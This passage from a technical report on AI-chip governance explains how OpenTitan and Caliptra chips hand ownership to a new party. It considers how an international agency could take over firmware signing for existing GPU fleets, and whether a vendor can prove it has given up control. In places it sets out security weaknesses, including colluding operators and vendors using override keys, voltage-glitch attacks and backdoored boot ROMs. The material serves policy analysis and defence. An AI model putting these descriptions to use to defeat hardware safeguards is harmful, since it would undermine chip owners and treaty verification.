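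Mathematical advances could also weaken an algorithm, even without a quantum computer. If somebody broke the only algorithm in a chip's ROM, no update could make its secure boot trustworthy again, and the owner would have to replace the chip.

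## How do chips designed to change owners hand over control?

OpenTitan and Caliptra both let a chip's owner, usually the company that runs the machine, pass its signing power to a new owner after the chip has shipped. CHIPS Alliance promotes Caliptra's version as a way for data centers to reuse hardware instead of scrapping it, and to transfer ownership of many machines automatically. Although the feature is unrelated to arms control, an agency could use the same procedure to become the owner of an AI chip. In both designs, the vendor would still keep some important powers.

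### OpenTitan: unlock, replace, activate

An OpenTitan chip boots in stages. The ROM checks a stage called ROM_EXT, which is signed by the Silicon Creator, the company that makes the chip and gives it its first identity. ROM_EXT then checks the owner's firmware against public keys in a file called the owner configuration. This file is in rewritable flash memory, so a new owner can replace it without burning a fuse.

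A draft specification from OpenTitan gives the owner several key pairs, so that the most valuable private key can stay locked away most of the time:

- The owner key signs the owner configuration, which lists all the other keys. OpenTitan suggests keeping it offline and requiring several people to approve its use.
- The unlock key signs the command that opens the chip to a change.
- The activate key signs the command that completes the change.
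- One or more application keys sign the owner's firmware.

The chip is always in one of five states, which determine whose configuration it will accept.

| State | Whose new configuration the chip accepts |
|---|---|
| LockedOwner | Normally nobody's |
| UnlockedSelf | The current owner's |
| UnlockedEndorsed | That of one new owner, whom the current owner has named |
| UnlockedAny | Anybody's |
| Recovery | Nobody's, because the chip has no owner and only its creator can repair it |

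The endorsed transfer is the safest method for a cloud company to hand one of these chips to the agency, because nobody else can claim the chip along the way.

1. The agency sends the company its public owner key. The company puts this key in an unlock command and signs the command with its unlock key. The command also contains the chip's serial number and a random number that the chip has generated, so it works only on that chip and only once.
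2. The chip restarts. ROM_EXT checks the signature, stores a hash of the agency's key and opens a spare page of memory for a new configuration. The company's configuration stays on the other page.
3. The agency writes its own configuration to the spare page, signs it with its owner key and restarts the chip. ROM_EXT checks that the configuration is valid and comes from the owner the company named.
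4. The agency loads its firmware into the unused half of the flash memory and restarts the chip again. If the firmware's signature is wrong, the chip starts the company's firmware instead, and the agency can try again.
5. Once its own firmware is running, the agency signs an activate command. At the next restart, ROM_EXT copies the agency's configuration over the company's and locks the chip.

The company can cancel the transfer at any point before step 5. After that, its keys no longer work on the chip, and it can't regain control unless the agency unlocks the chip. Every chip needs its own unlock and activate commands, so a fleet of a million chips would need a million signatures from the old owner and a million from the agency.

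### Caliptra: a counter made of fuses

Caliptra also keeps the owner's two public keys in a record in flash memory. The chip uses the first to check the owner's firmware and the second, the lock key, to check commands that change the ownership. The designers assume that attackers can write to the flash memory, so the chip has to recognize a forged or outdated record. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Device Ownership Transfer*, it does this with a row of fuses that serves as a counter.

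Each change of state burns one fuse, which raises the count *n* by one. When *n* is even, the chip has no permanent owner. When *n* is odd, the chip is locked to the owner in the record. The chip combines the count with a secret *R*, which no other chip has, to derive a sealing key *K*:

*K* = KDF(*R*, *m*), where *m* = *n* if *n* is odd, and *m* = *n* + 1 if *n* is even

KDF is a key-derivation function, which turns a secret and some other data into a new key. The chip uses *K* to compute a tag for the record:

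tag = HMAC-SHA-512(*K*, record)

An HMAC is a hash that also depends on a key, so nobody can compute the right tag without *K*. A locked chip derives *K* and checks the tag every time it starts.

A new chip has *n* = 0. When its first owner locks it, the chip seals the record with the key for *m* = 1 and then burns a fuse, so *n* becomes 1 and the same key will verify the record. When the owner unlocks the chip, *n* becomes 2. When the second owner locks it, the chip seals the new record with the key for *m* = 3 and burns another fuse, so *n* becomes 3. If somebody then copies the first owner's record back into the flash memory, the chip will check it with the key for *m* = 3, and the tag won't match. A record from another chip fails too, because that chip has a different *R*.

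A transfer uses three commands, which the server's management controller passes to the chip:

1. **Install** gives an ownerless chip the new owner's keys. The chip holds them in temporary memory, which it loses when the power goes off. This burns no fuse and requires no signature.
2. **Lock** makes the ownership permanent. The new owner signs the command with the private lock key, and the chip's firmware writes the sealed record to flash. After a restart, the chip's startup code checks the record and burns a fuse.
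3. **Unlock** releases the chip. The chip generates a random challenge, and the owner signs it with the private lock key. After a restart, the chip burns another fuse and erases the record.

The first lock therefore uses one fuse. Each later handover uses two, one for the old owner's unlock and one for the new owner's lock. With 128 fuses, a chip could have 64 successive owners, with one fuse left over. (CHIPS Alliance's example allows 256 changes of state with 128 fuses, which contradicts its rule of one fuse per change.) The 64-owner limit would hardly matter to an agency that expects to take over a chip once and perhaps pass it to a successor.

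A bigger problem is that the chip has no owner between unlock and the next lock. During that gap, anyone who can send commands through the management controller, which the data center's operator usually controls, can claim the chip. OpenTitan's endorsed transfer avoids this by naming the new owner in the unlock command. With Caliptra, inspectors would have to supervise the machine during the gap, or at least check afterward whose key the chip had accepted.

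Caliptra also has a "disabled" state, in which the record contains a lock key but no firmware key. The chip then doesn't require the owner's approval for firmware, but nobody else can claim it. An agency could reserve chips before an agreement took effect by putting its lock key in the record, and the chips would run the same firmware as before.

### What the vendor keeps

On OpenTitan, the agency could choose all the firmware above ROM_EXT, but the Silicon Creator would still sign ROM_EXT, which implements every rule in the transfer procedure. The Silicon Creator could therefore sign a version that ignored the owner configuration, and anyone able to install that version could take control of the chip.

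A second document, OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer*, describes a variant with only two states, locked and unlocked. In this variant, the Silicon Creator can endorse a new owner for an unlocked chip but can't unlock a locked one. That restriction is also part of ROM_EXT, so it would hold only as long as the Silicon Creator didn't change the code.

The agency might notice such a change. According to OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys*, the chip's attestation keys depend on a measurement of ROM_EXT, so a different ROM_EXT produces different keys. When the chip changes owners, it also gets a new secret seed, from which it derives an identity for the new owner. The owner's software can't read this seed, but ROM_EXT can, so a malicious ROM_EXT might leak it.

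Under version 2.0 of Caliptra's main specification (CHIPS Alliance, 2025), by contrast, both the vendor and the owner must sign the firmware, and the ROM checks both signatures. Device Ownership Transfer changes only whose key counts as the owner's. The Open Compute Project, the industry group that publishes the parent specification, likewise defines the transfer as a second-stage signature by the owner.

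So the agency would gain a veto over firmware, as it would by filling the blank owner field in the fuses. In the earlier example, a Caliptra chip owned by the agency wouldn't start version 7, the one without logging. But the agency couldn't install its own version 8 unless the vendor signed it too. If the vendor stopped signing, no one could update the chip's firmware, even to fix security holes.

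A veto would still be valuable if the first firmware were good enough, because the vendor could not quietly replace it. Unfortunately, the vendor also has an override key, which CHIPS Alliance describes as the "highest privilege key in the system". It exists for chips whose ownership record is damaged or missing. Such a chip starts in a recovery mode, and the management controller can restore the record if the owner has a backup. Without a backup, the vendor can sign a random challenge with the override key, and the chip then burns a fuse and becomes ownerless.

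The vendor can't use this key on a healthy, locked chip. But the record is in unprotected flash memory, where the data center's operator could damage it on purpose. The operator and the vendor could then remove the agency together:

1. The operator erases the record and any backup on the machine.
2. The chip restarts in recovery mode.
3. The vendor signs the challenge, and the chip becomes ownerless.
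4. The operator installs its own key and locks the chip again.

In an arms-control agreement, these two parties may well be on the same side, or even the same company. The agency could find out afterward, because two more fuses would have burned and the chip's reports would show a different owner. CHIPS Alliance's command tables also list a recovery command that checks a hash of the vendor's public keys, then writes a new record without burning a fuse. The agency would want to know who can use that command and what they can put in the record.

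| | OpenTitan | Caliptra |
|---|---|---|
| Where the owner's keys are | A configuration file in flash | A sealed record in flash, tied to a fuse counter |
| Fuses needed | None | One for the first lock, two for each later handover |
| Who can claim an unlocked chip | The named new owner, or anybody, as the old owner chooses | Anyone who can send the install command |
| What the new owner gains | Control of all firmware above ROM_EXT | A veto over firmware |
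| What the vendor keeps | The signature on ROM_EXT and the repair of ownerless chips | A required signature on firmware and the override key |

### Which AI chips have these features?

Neither project's documents name an AI accelerator that has adopted or announced either transfer feature. The closest candidates are the chips in which companies have committed to use Caliptra: according to CHIPS Alliance, Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips and AMD's server chips. Google's cloud chips could include its TPUs, but the specification doesn't name any models.

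Nvidia has signed the contribution license for the Caliptra specification, and one of its engineers is a contributor, but its GPUs don't necessarily use the design. Public documents on Hopper and Blackwell describe Nvidia's own security processor instead.

A chip can also contain Caliptra without supporting ownership transfer. CHIPS Alliance's version of the feature relies on a second microcontroller. The full Caliptra subsystem includes it, but the smaller core that some makers may prefer does not.

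OpenTitan ships in Chromebooks, according to *Mjolnir*. It is a small, separate chip, so a manufacturer could in principle use it as the external root of trust on a GPU board. Transferring ownership of the chip would let the agency control the board's check of the GPU firmware, but the GPU would still run its own check with the GPU vendor's key.

### What a complete handover would require

A chip designed for a full transfer would need blank slots for the vendor's trust anchor as well as the owner's, because the vendor's anchor determines who can write new firmware. Recent versions of Caliptra come fairly close to this. Its main specification has fuses for a single hash of the vendor's list of keys, but the reference fuse map in CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* has 16 slots for such hashes and bits that mark which slots are valid. The slots take up only 768 bytes in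 total.

A chip maker could fill one slot and leave the rest blank. Years later, the agency could burn the hash of its own key list into a blank slot, install firmware it has signed, and invalidate the vendor's slot. At the next restart, the chip would accept the agency's firmware and reject the vendor's. This would transfer firmware signing outright, which neither ownership feature does.

The guide doesn't propose this. It lists all 16 slots for programming in the factory, and a maker can permanently lock that part of the fuse memory before shipping the chip. Locking would also be awkward for the agency, because a lock applies to a whole partition, and the reference map puts 15 of the 16 slots in the same partition as the owner's field and the validity bits. If the agency locked that partition to stop others from adding keys, it could no longer add a successor's key or invalidate a slot.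 A better layout would give each slot its own lock.

Burning the fuses also requires permission. CHIPS Alliance's *In-Field Fuse Programming (IFP) Specification* requires authorization for every command to burn them but lets the chip maker decide who gives it and how. If only the vendor can authorize these commands, it can block the transfer by refusing. To prevent this, the maker would have to design the chip to accept authorization from the agency or a group of states.

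The handover also requires a way to end the vendor's override. The ROM in CHIPS Alliance's design permanently disables the override if the fuses for the vendor's recovery key are all zero. This only helps with chips that left the factory without a recovery key, since burned fuses can't go back to zero. For makers who want to change the recovery key in the field, CHIPS Alliance suggests several key slots with revocation bits. The agency could use these bits to revoke every recovery key once it had taken over.

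Without an override, a chip whose ownership record is damaged will never start normally again unless somebody has a backup, so the agency would have to keep backups for the whole fleet. These are fairly safe to store because the seal ties each record to one chip and one value of the counter.

Finally, the agency would need room for a second certificate chain. Caliptra already allows an owner's certificate authority to certify the chip's identity keys alongside the vendor's, but CHIPS Alliance leaves the procedure to the owner. Space is a minor issue, but one post-quantum signature takes up 4,627 bytes, compared with 96 for an elliptic-curve signature, so the certificates should be stored in flash memory or on a server. Room for a second chain is the easiest requirement to drop, since verifiers can keep the agency's certificates themselves.

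If the agency also wanted to give each Caliptra chip a fresh identity secret, it would be simpler to burn the secret before locking ownership than afterward. On some chips, the key that seals the ownership record depends on this secret, so burning a new one invalidates the record. CHIPS Alliance warns that this can "brick" a device (make it unusable) and describes a way to reseal the record during the change.

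Changing an OpenTitan chip's owner doesn't hand over control of ROM_EXT. According to OpenTitan, the factory can install root keys for owners that act as "effective Silicon Creators". An agency with this status could sign ROM_EXT from the day the chip shipped, but only if it existed and had the maker's cooperation before production began. An agency empowered by a later treaty would need a blank, writable slot for the creator's key, which OpenTitan's factory procedure doesn't leave.

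### Is a transfer feature too dangerous to build?

Many security engineers would object that a procedure for replacing a chip's keys also gives attackers a target. Someone who stole a Caliptra owner's private lock key could release the owner's chips and claim them. CHIPS Alliance acknowledges that its scheme doesn't protect against theft of the lock key or the vendor's override key. If chips had blank anchor slots, an attacker who found a way to burn fuses could also install their own key before the agency did.

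The code that handles a transfer can also have bugs. *Mjolnir*'s threat model for OpenTitan includes ownership changes among the inputs an attacker may control. CHIPS Alliance calls the code that burns the fuses complex and error-prone. Nobody can fix that code in a finished chip if it is in ROM, but if it is in updatable firmware, the agency has to trust whoever signs the updates.

*Mjolnir*, from November 2026, gives some idea of how many bugs this kind of code contains. It describes a team of AI agents that looks for security flaws in roots of trust. Some agents read the source code and report suspected bugs, others try to refute the reports, and another writes tests that reproduce the bugs the others couldn't refute. The researchers ran the agents on six pieces of firmware and hardware code from Caliptra, OpenTitan and a third open project, OpenPRoT.

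The projects' maintainers confirmed 64 of the findings as previously unknown, security-relevant bugs. Of these, 37 were in the firmware that Caliptra runs after startup, and 27 were in the other five targets. When Caliptra's maintainers judged findings without knowing which system had produced them, they confirmed 83% to 100%, depending on the AI model.

The count of 64 bugs overstates the number of ways to steal a chip. It includes missing safeguards that would matter only to an attacker with some further ability, such as physical access, and the researchers didn't require a working attack on real hardware. It also covers root-of-trust code in general, not just the transfer features. Still, the kinds of bugs are worrying for a transfer. The researchers also studied 34 known bugs in Caliptra's core firmware, and 15 of them involved failures in checks that a handover depends on: missing authorization,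 faulty checks of identities or signatures, or data that could change between the check and its use.

A clean scan wouldn't prove that the code was safe, either. The system found 17 of the 34 known bugs with Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest model reported. With the weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash, it found 10, and its reviewing agents wrongly dismissed 8 others that it had spotted. In five scans with Flash, 16 of 25 issues turned up only once.

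The designers mainly try to find the bugs before the chips ship. *Mjolnir* now checks proposed code changes in three root-of-trust projects and scanned more than 800 changes in four months. This is possible partly because the code is open. Outsiders can't check the mostly closed firmware on Nvidia's GPUs in the same way, so they don't know whether it has fewer bugs.

The designs also limit what a thief can do with one stolen key. An OpenTitan owner can configure the chip so that the unlock key allows updates by the same owner but not a transfer to anyone else. A thief would then also need the owner key, which should be kept offline. In Caliptra, every command that burns an ownership fuse requires a signature, and the main firmware can only request the change, which separate startup code carries out.

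An OpenTitan customer that never wants to transfer its chips can have the factory turn off ownership transfer. This makes sense for a company worried about thieves, but it would rule out a handover to the agency through this feature. It also makes recovery harder if the owner's keys leak, the problem MSI had with Boot Guard.

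## How could an existing fleet be moved to an international agency?

The agency has roughly six ways to take over AI chips that are already running, ranging from collecting the vendor's private keys to waiting until owners replace the chips. The choice depends mostly on which of the four powers (firmware signing, the attestation root, reference values and revocation) the agreement requires.

### Handing over the private keys

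The simplest route is for the vendor to give the agency its private keys. This transfers all four powers at once, and it works on any chip because nothing in the chip has to change. The agency's firmware passes the chip's check against its fuses because it is signed with the same keys the vendor used.

The vendor may have kept copies of the keys. It probably also uses the same signing keys for every chip of a given model, wherever the chip is. If so, an agency that received Nvidia's keys would control firmware for chips in countries that never joined the agreement, and it would have to sign security fixes for those chips too.

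An unwilling operator can keep running the old firmware. To reverse the transfer, the agency would hand the keys back, but the vendor would then have to worry that copies of them remained.

### A final update from the vendor

The handover would work as in the earlier example of a chip with four key slots. The vendor's last firmware release adds the agency's key, and the agency then revokes the vendor's keys. This transfers only firmware signing, so the other three powers have to be transferred separately, at the verifier. The chip also needs a blank, writable key slot, and no public document shows that an Nvidia GPU has one.

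A weaker version needs no slot. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes an update rule written in updatable code. The code holds a list of *n* approved signers and accepts an update only if at least *k* of them have signed it. An update can also change the list or *k*. A vendor could put such a rule into its last release and add the agency to the list. But the read-only code underneath would still accept anything the vendor signed, including a release without the rule.

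Operators can also refuse the update, so Petrie and Aarne propose licenses that expire. A chip stops working unless it regularly receives a new license. Each license specifies the oldest firmware version allowed, so chips without the update soon stop running. Licenses can be delivered through any channel, so this also works for data centers with no internet connection.

With three-month licenses, an operator can ignore a new rule for up to three months, but very short licenses burden everyone. If the chip measures time by counting its own clock cycles, an operator could also save up licensed time by leaving chips idle.

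The licensing rule works only on chips whose firmware already contains it. It can enforce every update except the one that installs it, so that first update needs the operator's consent or a government's order. Once the agency has revoked the vendor's keys, nobody can restore them.

### Countersigning

The vendor can keep its key while the agency adds a second required signature. Caliptra supports this in hardware, through the owner's signature. On other chips, the vendor would have to add a check for the second signature to its firmware, and could later remove that check.

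A vendor would probably prefer this route because it could keep fixing its own products. The route also protects better against key theft, since someone who stole only the agency's key could not sign working firmware. However, the vendor can stop all updates by refusing to sign, and an operator can stay on the last version that both parties approved. On Caliptra, the agency could later give up its veto if its key was stored in flash memory, but not if the key's hash was stored in fuses.

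### New certificates for existing keys

The agency can also leave the chips unchanged and replace the vendor's certificates with its own. Inspectors visit the data center, disconnect a server from the network so that no other machine can respond in its place, and request an attestation report from each GPU. They record each GPU's permanent identity key, and the agency signs its own certificate for that key.

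Using its own list, the agency takes over the attestation root, the reference values and certificate revocation, but only for verifiers that use the list. Each chip needs a device key that never leaves it, which the H100 appears to have. The agency can undo the arrangement by deleting the list.

Several states may not trust a single list of keys. For newly made devices, Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring production publish its own table of device keys, so that outsiders can check whether the tables agree. Inspectors from rival states could each publish such a table for the chips in a data center. Nobody tracked the chips already in use when they left the factory, but Baker and colleagues think inspectors could perhaps verify many of their locations and owners retroactively.

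The vendor still signs the firmware, which could undermine the transfer. If vendor-signed firmware can use the identity key, a malicious version could sign false reports, and the agency's certificate would make them look genuine. An unwilling operator could also simply hide chips from the inspectors.

### Adding a device or an enclosure

Taking over a chip's keys doesn't fix flaws in the chip. Petrie and Aarne describe a common attack in which someone disturbs the chip's voltage at the exact moment it checks a signature. On a chip without protection, the check can pass when it should fail, which lets the attacker run unsigned firmware no matter who holds the keys.

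Baker and colleagues argue for devices outside the chip largely because flaws in the chip itself are hard to fix. If one chip both runs the AI work and checks it, improving its security may mean delaying or replacing an expensive product, and manufacturers can't repair most hardware flaws after production. A separate device can be simple and openly designed, and both sides can inspect it before technicians attach it to existing servers. If it turns out to be flawed, states can replace it and keep the GPU.

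Petrie and Aarne list several places to put one:

- An expansion slot. Some server trays for Blackwell GPUs have eight slots for storage drives, and not all of them may be in use. A device there might be able to read the GPU's memory directly. At the time of their report, however, Nvidia's protected mode blocked such access.
- The network card. This card carries data between servers, so a secure version could watch or block that traffic. Petrie and Aarne consider it the most promising part for outsiders to modify. Amazon already uses its own network cards with Nvidia GPUs, which shows that another company can supply the part. Reprogramming an existing Nvidia card would require Nvidia's cooperation again.
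- The server's management module. On many servers it plugs in, so it is fairly easy to replace, and it already receives data such as power use. But it is not on the main data path, so an attacker could more easily feed it false readings.

An operator could unplug or bypass any of these, so they need physical protection. Tamper-evident enclosures show inspectors if somebody has opened them. Tamper-responsive ones also disable the chip, for example by discharging capacitors through it. Petrie and Aarne think the best current enclosures are very hard to defeat, but that a state could probably defeat them.

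The enclosure can surround one chip, a tray, a rack or something larger. Bigger enclosures are quicker to design but need opening more often. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's Llama 3 training run, which had 466 interruptions in 54 days on 16,000 H100s. Confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected ones. At that rate, a sealed rack of 72 GPUs would have up to 11 hardware interruptions a year. Some would need only a restart, and designers could include spare GPUs, but inspectors would still need to supervise many repairs.

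Monitoring can also take place at the boundary of the whole cluster, without using the GPUs' keys. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes putting taps on every data cable between a cluster and the outside world. The taps compute hashes of everything that passes. An auditor can later demand the original data behind a hash and have a privacy-preserving facility check it. A gateway device removes hidden channels, such as messages encoded in the timing of traffic. Neither side has to trust the other's processor, because the design uses passive optical splitters and joint coin-flipping protocols.

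Baker and colleagues acknowledge that external devices have to infer what a chip is doing, which leaves room for error, and that network taps are useful only if the traffic is unencrypted or the inspectors have the decryption key. Keeping the margin of error small may require a separate device for every data-center AI chip, which would mean making and installing millions. One device per rack would be much cheaper but less precise.

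The GPU vendor keeps all four of its powers in this route. The agency gets equivalent powers over the new device, and the vendor's control of the GPU matters less because the agency no longer relies mainly on the GPU's reports.

### Waiting for replacement

Finally, the agency could wait for owners to buy new chips with its key, or a blank slot for it, built in. This can transfer all four powers to the agency, leaving the vendor with only whatever control the design allows it and any backdoor it hid. But an unwilling operator can keep using old chips or buy more second-hand.

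| Route | Powers that move | What the chip must support | What the vendor can still do | How an operator could hold out | Can anyone reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key handover | All four | Nothing new | Everything, if it kept copies | Keep the old firmware | Yes, but the agency may keep copies |
| Final update | Firmware signing; the rest move at the verifier | A blank, writable key slot | Nothing through its old signing keys | Refuse the update | No |
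| Countersigning | A veto over firmware | A check for two signatures | Block updates; remove a check that exists only in firmware | Stay on the last approved version | Yes in flash, no in fuses |
| New certificates | Attestation root, reference values, revocation of certificates | A device key that stays in the chip | Sign any firmware, perhaps including firmware that fakes reports | Hide chips or refuse inspectors | Yes |
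| Added device or enclosure | None in the GPU; the agency controls the new device | A suitable slot, replaceable part or space for an enclosure | Control the GPU's firmware | Unplug, bypass or open the device | Yes, by removing it |
| Replacement | All four | A new design | Whatever the design allows | Keep the old chips | Depends on the design |

An agency could combine these routes by starting with certificates, which need no cooperation from the chip's designers, and adding devices at the sites that worry it most. If the chips have a spare key slot, certificates are also a good first step toward a final update, because the agency needs a reliable list of chips before it starts changing their keys.

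### Moving 100,000 GPUs

Suppose a cloud company has bought 100,000 Blackwell GPUs, with four to a tray and 72 to a rack, for a total of 25,000 trays and about 1,390 racks. Suppose also that each GPU has one spare key slot, which is the most generous assumption in the example.

The inspectors first enrol the GPUs, starting from the vendor's sales records and looking for every GPU on the list. They find 97,000 running and 2,000 offline, in repair or in storage as spares. The other 1,000 are missing. If 20 teams each process 40 trays a day, they finish in about 31 working days. The operator can't pass off one GPU as two, because each has a different identity key.

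The inspectors should also take some GPUs apart to look for tampering. If a fraction *p* of the fleet is fake or modified, a random sample of *n* GPUs contains at least one of them with probability:

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

A sample of 300 GPUs gives a 95% chance of catching a fraud that affects 1% of the fleet. For a fraud that affects 0.1%, or about 100 GPUs, the same chance requires a sample of around 3,000. Both figures assume that the examiners would recognize a modified GPU, which is optimistic for subtle changes.

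The agency then updates the fleet in stages. Each GPU goes through the same handover as the four-slot chip, signing one report when the agency's firmware is running and another after the agency has revoked the vendor's keys.

The trial stages have to include the revocation, the step where a mistake could permanently disable a GPU. If *n* GPUs go through the trials without a failure, the true failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, provided that failures are independent. After two racks (144 GPUs) without a loss, the failure rate could still be about 2%, or 2,000 disabled GPUs across the fleet. Fourteen racks without a loss would lower that limit to about 300 GPUs, and 140 racks would lower it to about 30.

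If each trial stage lasts two weeks and the operator can then spare 10,000 GPUs a week, the updates would take about 15 weeks and the whole job around five months. Even if every GPU were out of service for a full day, the operator would lose only about 0.3% of a year's computing.

Some updates will fail. A reasonable guess is 1% on the first attempt, since Microsoft's failure rate on its own PCs was below that, though GPUs may behave quite differently. If a second attempt fixes 90% of those failures, about 100 GPUs will still not be updated. Perhaps half of them won't start. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, assumes Blackwell systems cost $33,000 to $42,000 per GPU, so losing that half would cost about $2 million. The other half will still run but accept the vendor's key, so the inspectors should remove them.

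The offline GPUs need disproportionate care because a spare in a warehouse still accepts the vendor's firmware, and will still accept it in five years. Inspectors would have to start each one on a test bench and update it there. If 300 of the 2,000 don't start, the inspectors should destroy them or lock them away under seal, because somebody might later repair a GPU that the company had listed as broken.

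| Item | GPUs | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| In the vendor's sales records | 100,000 | Given |
| Missing | 1,000 | Assumption (1%) |
| Offline | 2,000 | Assumption (2%) |
| Offline and won't start on the bench | 300 | Assumption |
| Enrolled and ready to update | 98,700 | Calculation |
| Fail the first update | 987 | Assumption (1%, based loosely on Microsoft's PCs) |
| Still failing after a second attempt | 99 | Assumption (one in ten) |
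| Accept only the agency's key at the end | 98,601 | Calculation |

The inspection and update speeds are also assumptions, but they don't affect the most important result, that the missing GPUs outnumber the failed updates by ten to one.

A thousand missing GPUs could be hard to find. At up to 1,200 watts each, they would draw 1.2 megawatts, or about 2.4 with cooling and other equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) says that satellites reliably detect data centers above 10 megawatts but might miss smaller ones. A data center could run roughly 4,000 of these GPUs on less than 10 megawatts.

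The assumption that only 1% are missing may also be far too low for the world as a whole. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the company that owns them. The remainder includes 1.1 million attributed to China generally and 3.4 million that belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Many of these are probably in ordinary use, and a treaty that required declarations would reveal them. Smuggled chips are another matter. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of computing power into China by the end of 2025. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100.)

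A ban on enormous training runs could still work if some chips were missing. But *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that running an existing model takes relatively few chips, so an agreement that restricts this use would need to cover virtually every relevant cluster.

The agency can make losses harder to conceal. One method that Avellar and Grunewald survey is to request the return of randomly chosen chips at short notice, which a company can't do for chips it has secretly sold. Another is to measure how long a chip takes to answer trusted servers at known locations, which puts an upper limit on its distance from them. Neither method will find a chip that nobody admits to having, but the agency can put expiring licenses into its new firmware so that any GPU that disappears after the migration stops working when its license runs out.

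If the GPUs have no spare slot, the migration ends after enrolment. The agency would have its own certificates for 98,700 GPUs within about six weeks, but Nvidia would still sign their firmware.

### Is it better to migrate or to replace?

Replacing chips early is very expensive. At Epoch AI's prices, 100,000 new Blackwell GPUs would cost $3.3 billion to $4.2 billion. Baker and colleagues estimate $120 billion for 4 million H100s at $30,000 each, and Nvidia had shipped about 4 million Hopper GPUs outside China by October 2025. Replacing chips at the end of their normal life would add little to what their owners already planned to spend, and its main drawback is that it would take longer.

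The industry's growth would make the transition much shorter. The five largest designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by late 2025, and the computing capacity sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If that growth continued, the chips installed today would provide about 16% of total capacity after two years and 6% after three, even if nobody retired any.

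The new chips have to be developed first, though. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. Metering is a more demanding feature than a spare key slot. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with integrated security hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development. They think retrofitted devices or modified firmware could be ready in two to four years if integration went smoothly.

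A simple model gives similar figures. Suppose suitable chips start shipping after *T* years and every maker switches at once. If total capacity grows by a factor of *g* each year, the older chips fall to a tenth of it after:

*T* + ln 10 / ln *g* years

With *g* = 2.5, the second term is about 2.5 years, so the answer is 4 years if *T* is 18 months and 6.5 years if *T* is four years. But the stock of unsuitable chips keeps growing while the agency waits, and after 18 months it would be about four times its current size.

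An agreement could also slow its own replacement program by capping chip production, as several proposals would. If growth fell to 1.5 times a year, the second term would rise from 2.5 years to 5.7, and owners would have more reason to keep their old chips.

Chips also stay in use after they stop being the best. Epoch AI analyzed five recent designs and found that the median time from a chip's release to the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5. It counted a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training compute when published. Epoch AI puts the typical service life at three to six years, so a GPU installed in late 2026 may still be running in 2032.

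Replacement is therefore too slow for an agreement that has to work within a year or two, and the agency would need certificates, external devices or both. Over a longer period, most of the chips that matter to the agency haven't been made yet. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026 alone. At that rate, Broadcom ships a fleet the size of the one in the example every 11 or 12 days.

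New chips will help only if their makers include a spare, writable key slot. Nvidia has recently begun shipping its Rubin GPUs, according to Epoch AI. If the Rubin GPUs have no such slot, the first Nvidia chips that could accept the agency's key would come from a later design.

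## Can anyone prove that the vendor has given up its power?

If the migration of 100,000 GPUs went as planned, 98,601 of them would start the agency's firmware and reject the vendor's. But the vendor designed these chips, wrote their first code and installed their secrets, so it may have kept other ways to control them or to fake their reports. The agency can rule out some of these fairly well, but the best available evidence against others is weak.

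| What the vendor may have kept | Best evidence against it | How strong is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of firmware signing keys | The chip refuses test firmware that carries the old signatures | Strong, if the boot ROM is honest |
| Records of device secrets from the factory | Inspectors add new secrets on site | Fairly strong where the chip allows it; otherwise there is none |
| Debug-unlock keys | Opening the chip for debugging changes its identity key | Moderate, because the vendor designed the circuit that does this |
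| Old firmware with valid signatures | The chip has revoked the key behind those signatures | Strong, if the boot ROM is honest |
| Hidden circuits in some chips | Microscope images of a random sample | Good on older manufacturing processes, unproven on current ones |
| A flaw in the design of every chip | Experts review the whole design | Weak for a large, closed chip |

On Caliptra chips with ownership transfer, the vendor's override key belongs on this list too.

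### Why nobody can prove that a key is gone

A private key is a short piece of data, and copying it leaves no mark on the original. A vendor that destroys a key in front of inspectors has shown only that one copy is gone. The inspectors could search the vendor's offices for other copies, but they would miss any stored elsewhere, such as on a memory card in a bank vault.

Deletion is easiest to prove when the key is kept in a hardware security module, a hardened device that stores private keys and signs without releasing them. If observers watched the vendor generate a key inside a new module, checked that nobody could export the key, and kept the module sealed until they destroyed the module, they would have good reason to believe that no copy exists.

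This doesn't help with chips already in use, since no international observers are known to have been present when the vendors generated the keys. A vendor also has a strong reason to keep backups, because it couldn't update its products if it lost its only signing key. The module itself may also have flaws. One hardware security expert told Baker and colleagues that researchers had broken the security guarantees of such modules every time they obtained one.

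Revoking the key on the chip is the stronger step because it makes every copy of the key useless on that chip, including any the vendor kept. Baker and colleagues think secure revocation is needed whenever a verifier doesn't trust the hardware's designer.

Inspectors can also test a revocation:

1. Before the handover, the vendor signs a harmless piece of test firmware with each of its keys.
2. The inspectors check that all of these start on a chip that still accepts the vendor's keys. Otherwise the vendor could supply faulty firmware that would fail on any chip.
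3. After the revocation, the inspectors try the same firmware on a random selection of chips. Every chip should refuse all of it.

A boot ROM with a backdoor could still pass this test by rejecting the test firmware but accepting a vendor-signed release that contained a secret marker. The inspectors would have to examine the ROM itself to rule this out.

If a chip has no spare key slot, the agency can't revoke the vendor's last key without disabling the chip. It would have to take over the private key and trust the vendor's claim that no copies remain. Criminal penalties and rewards for whistleblowers would make that claim more credible but wouldn't prove it.

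Copies of the attestation root's private key are less of a problem. Once the agency has its own list of device keys, its verifiers can stop accepting the vendor's root, and they will then reject any new certificates the vendor signs with it.

### Factory secrets, debug keys and old firmware

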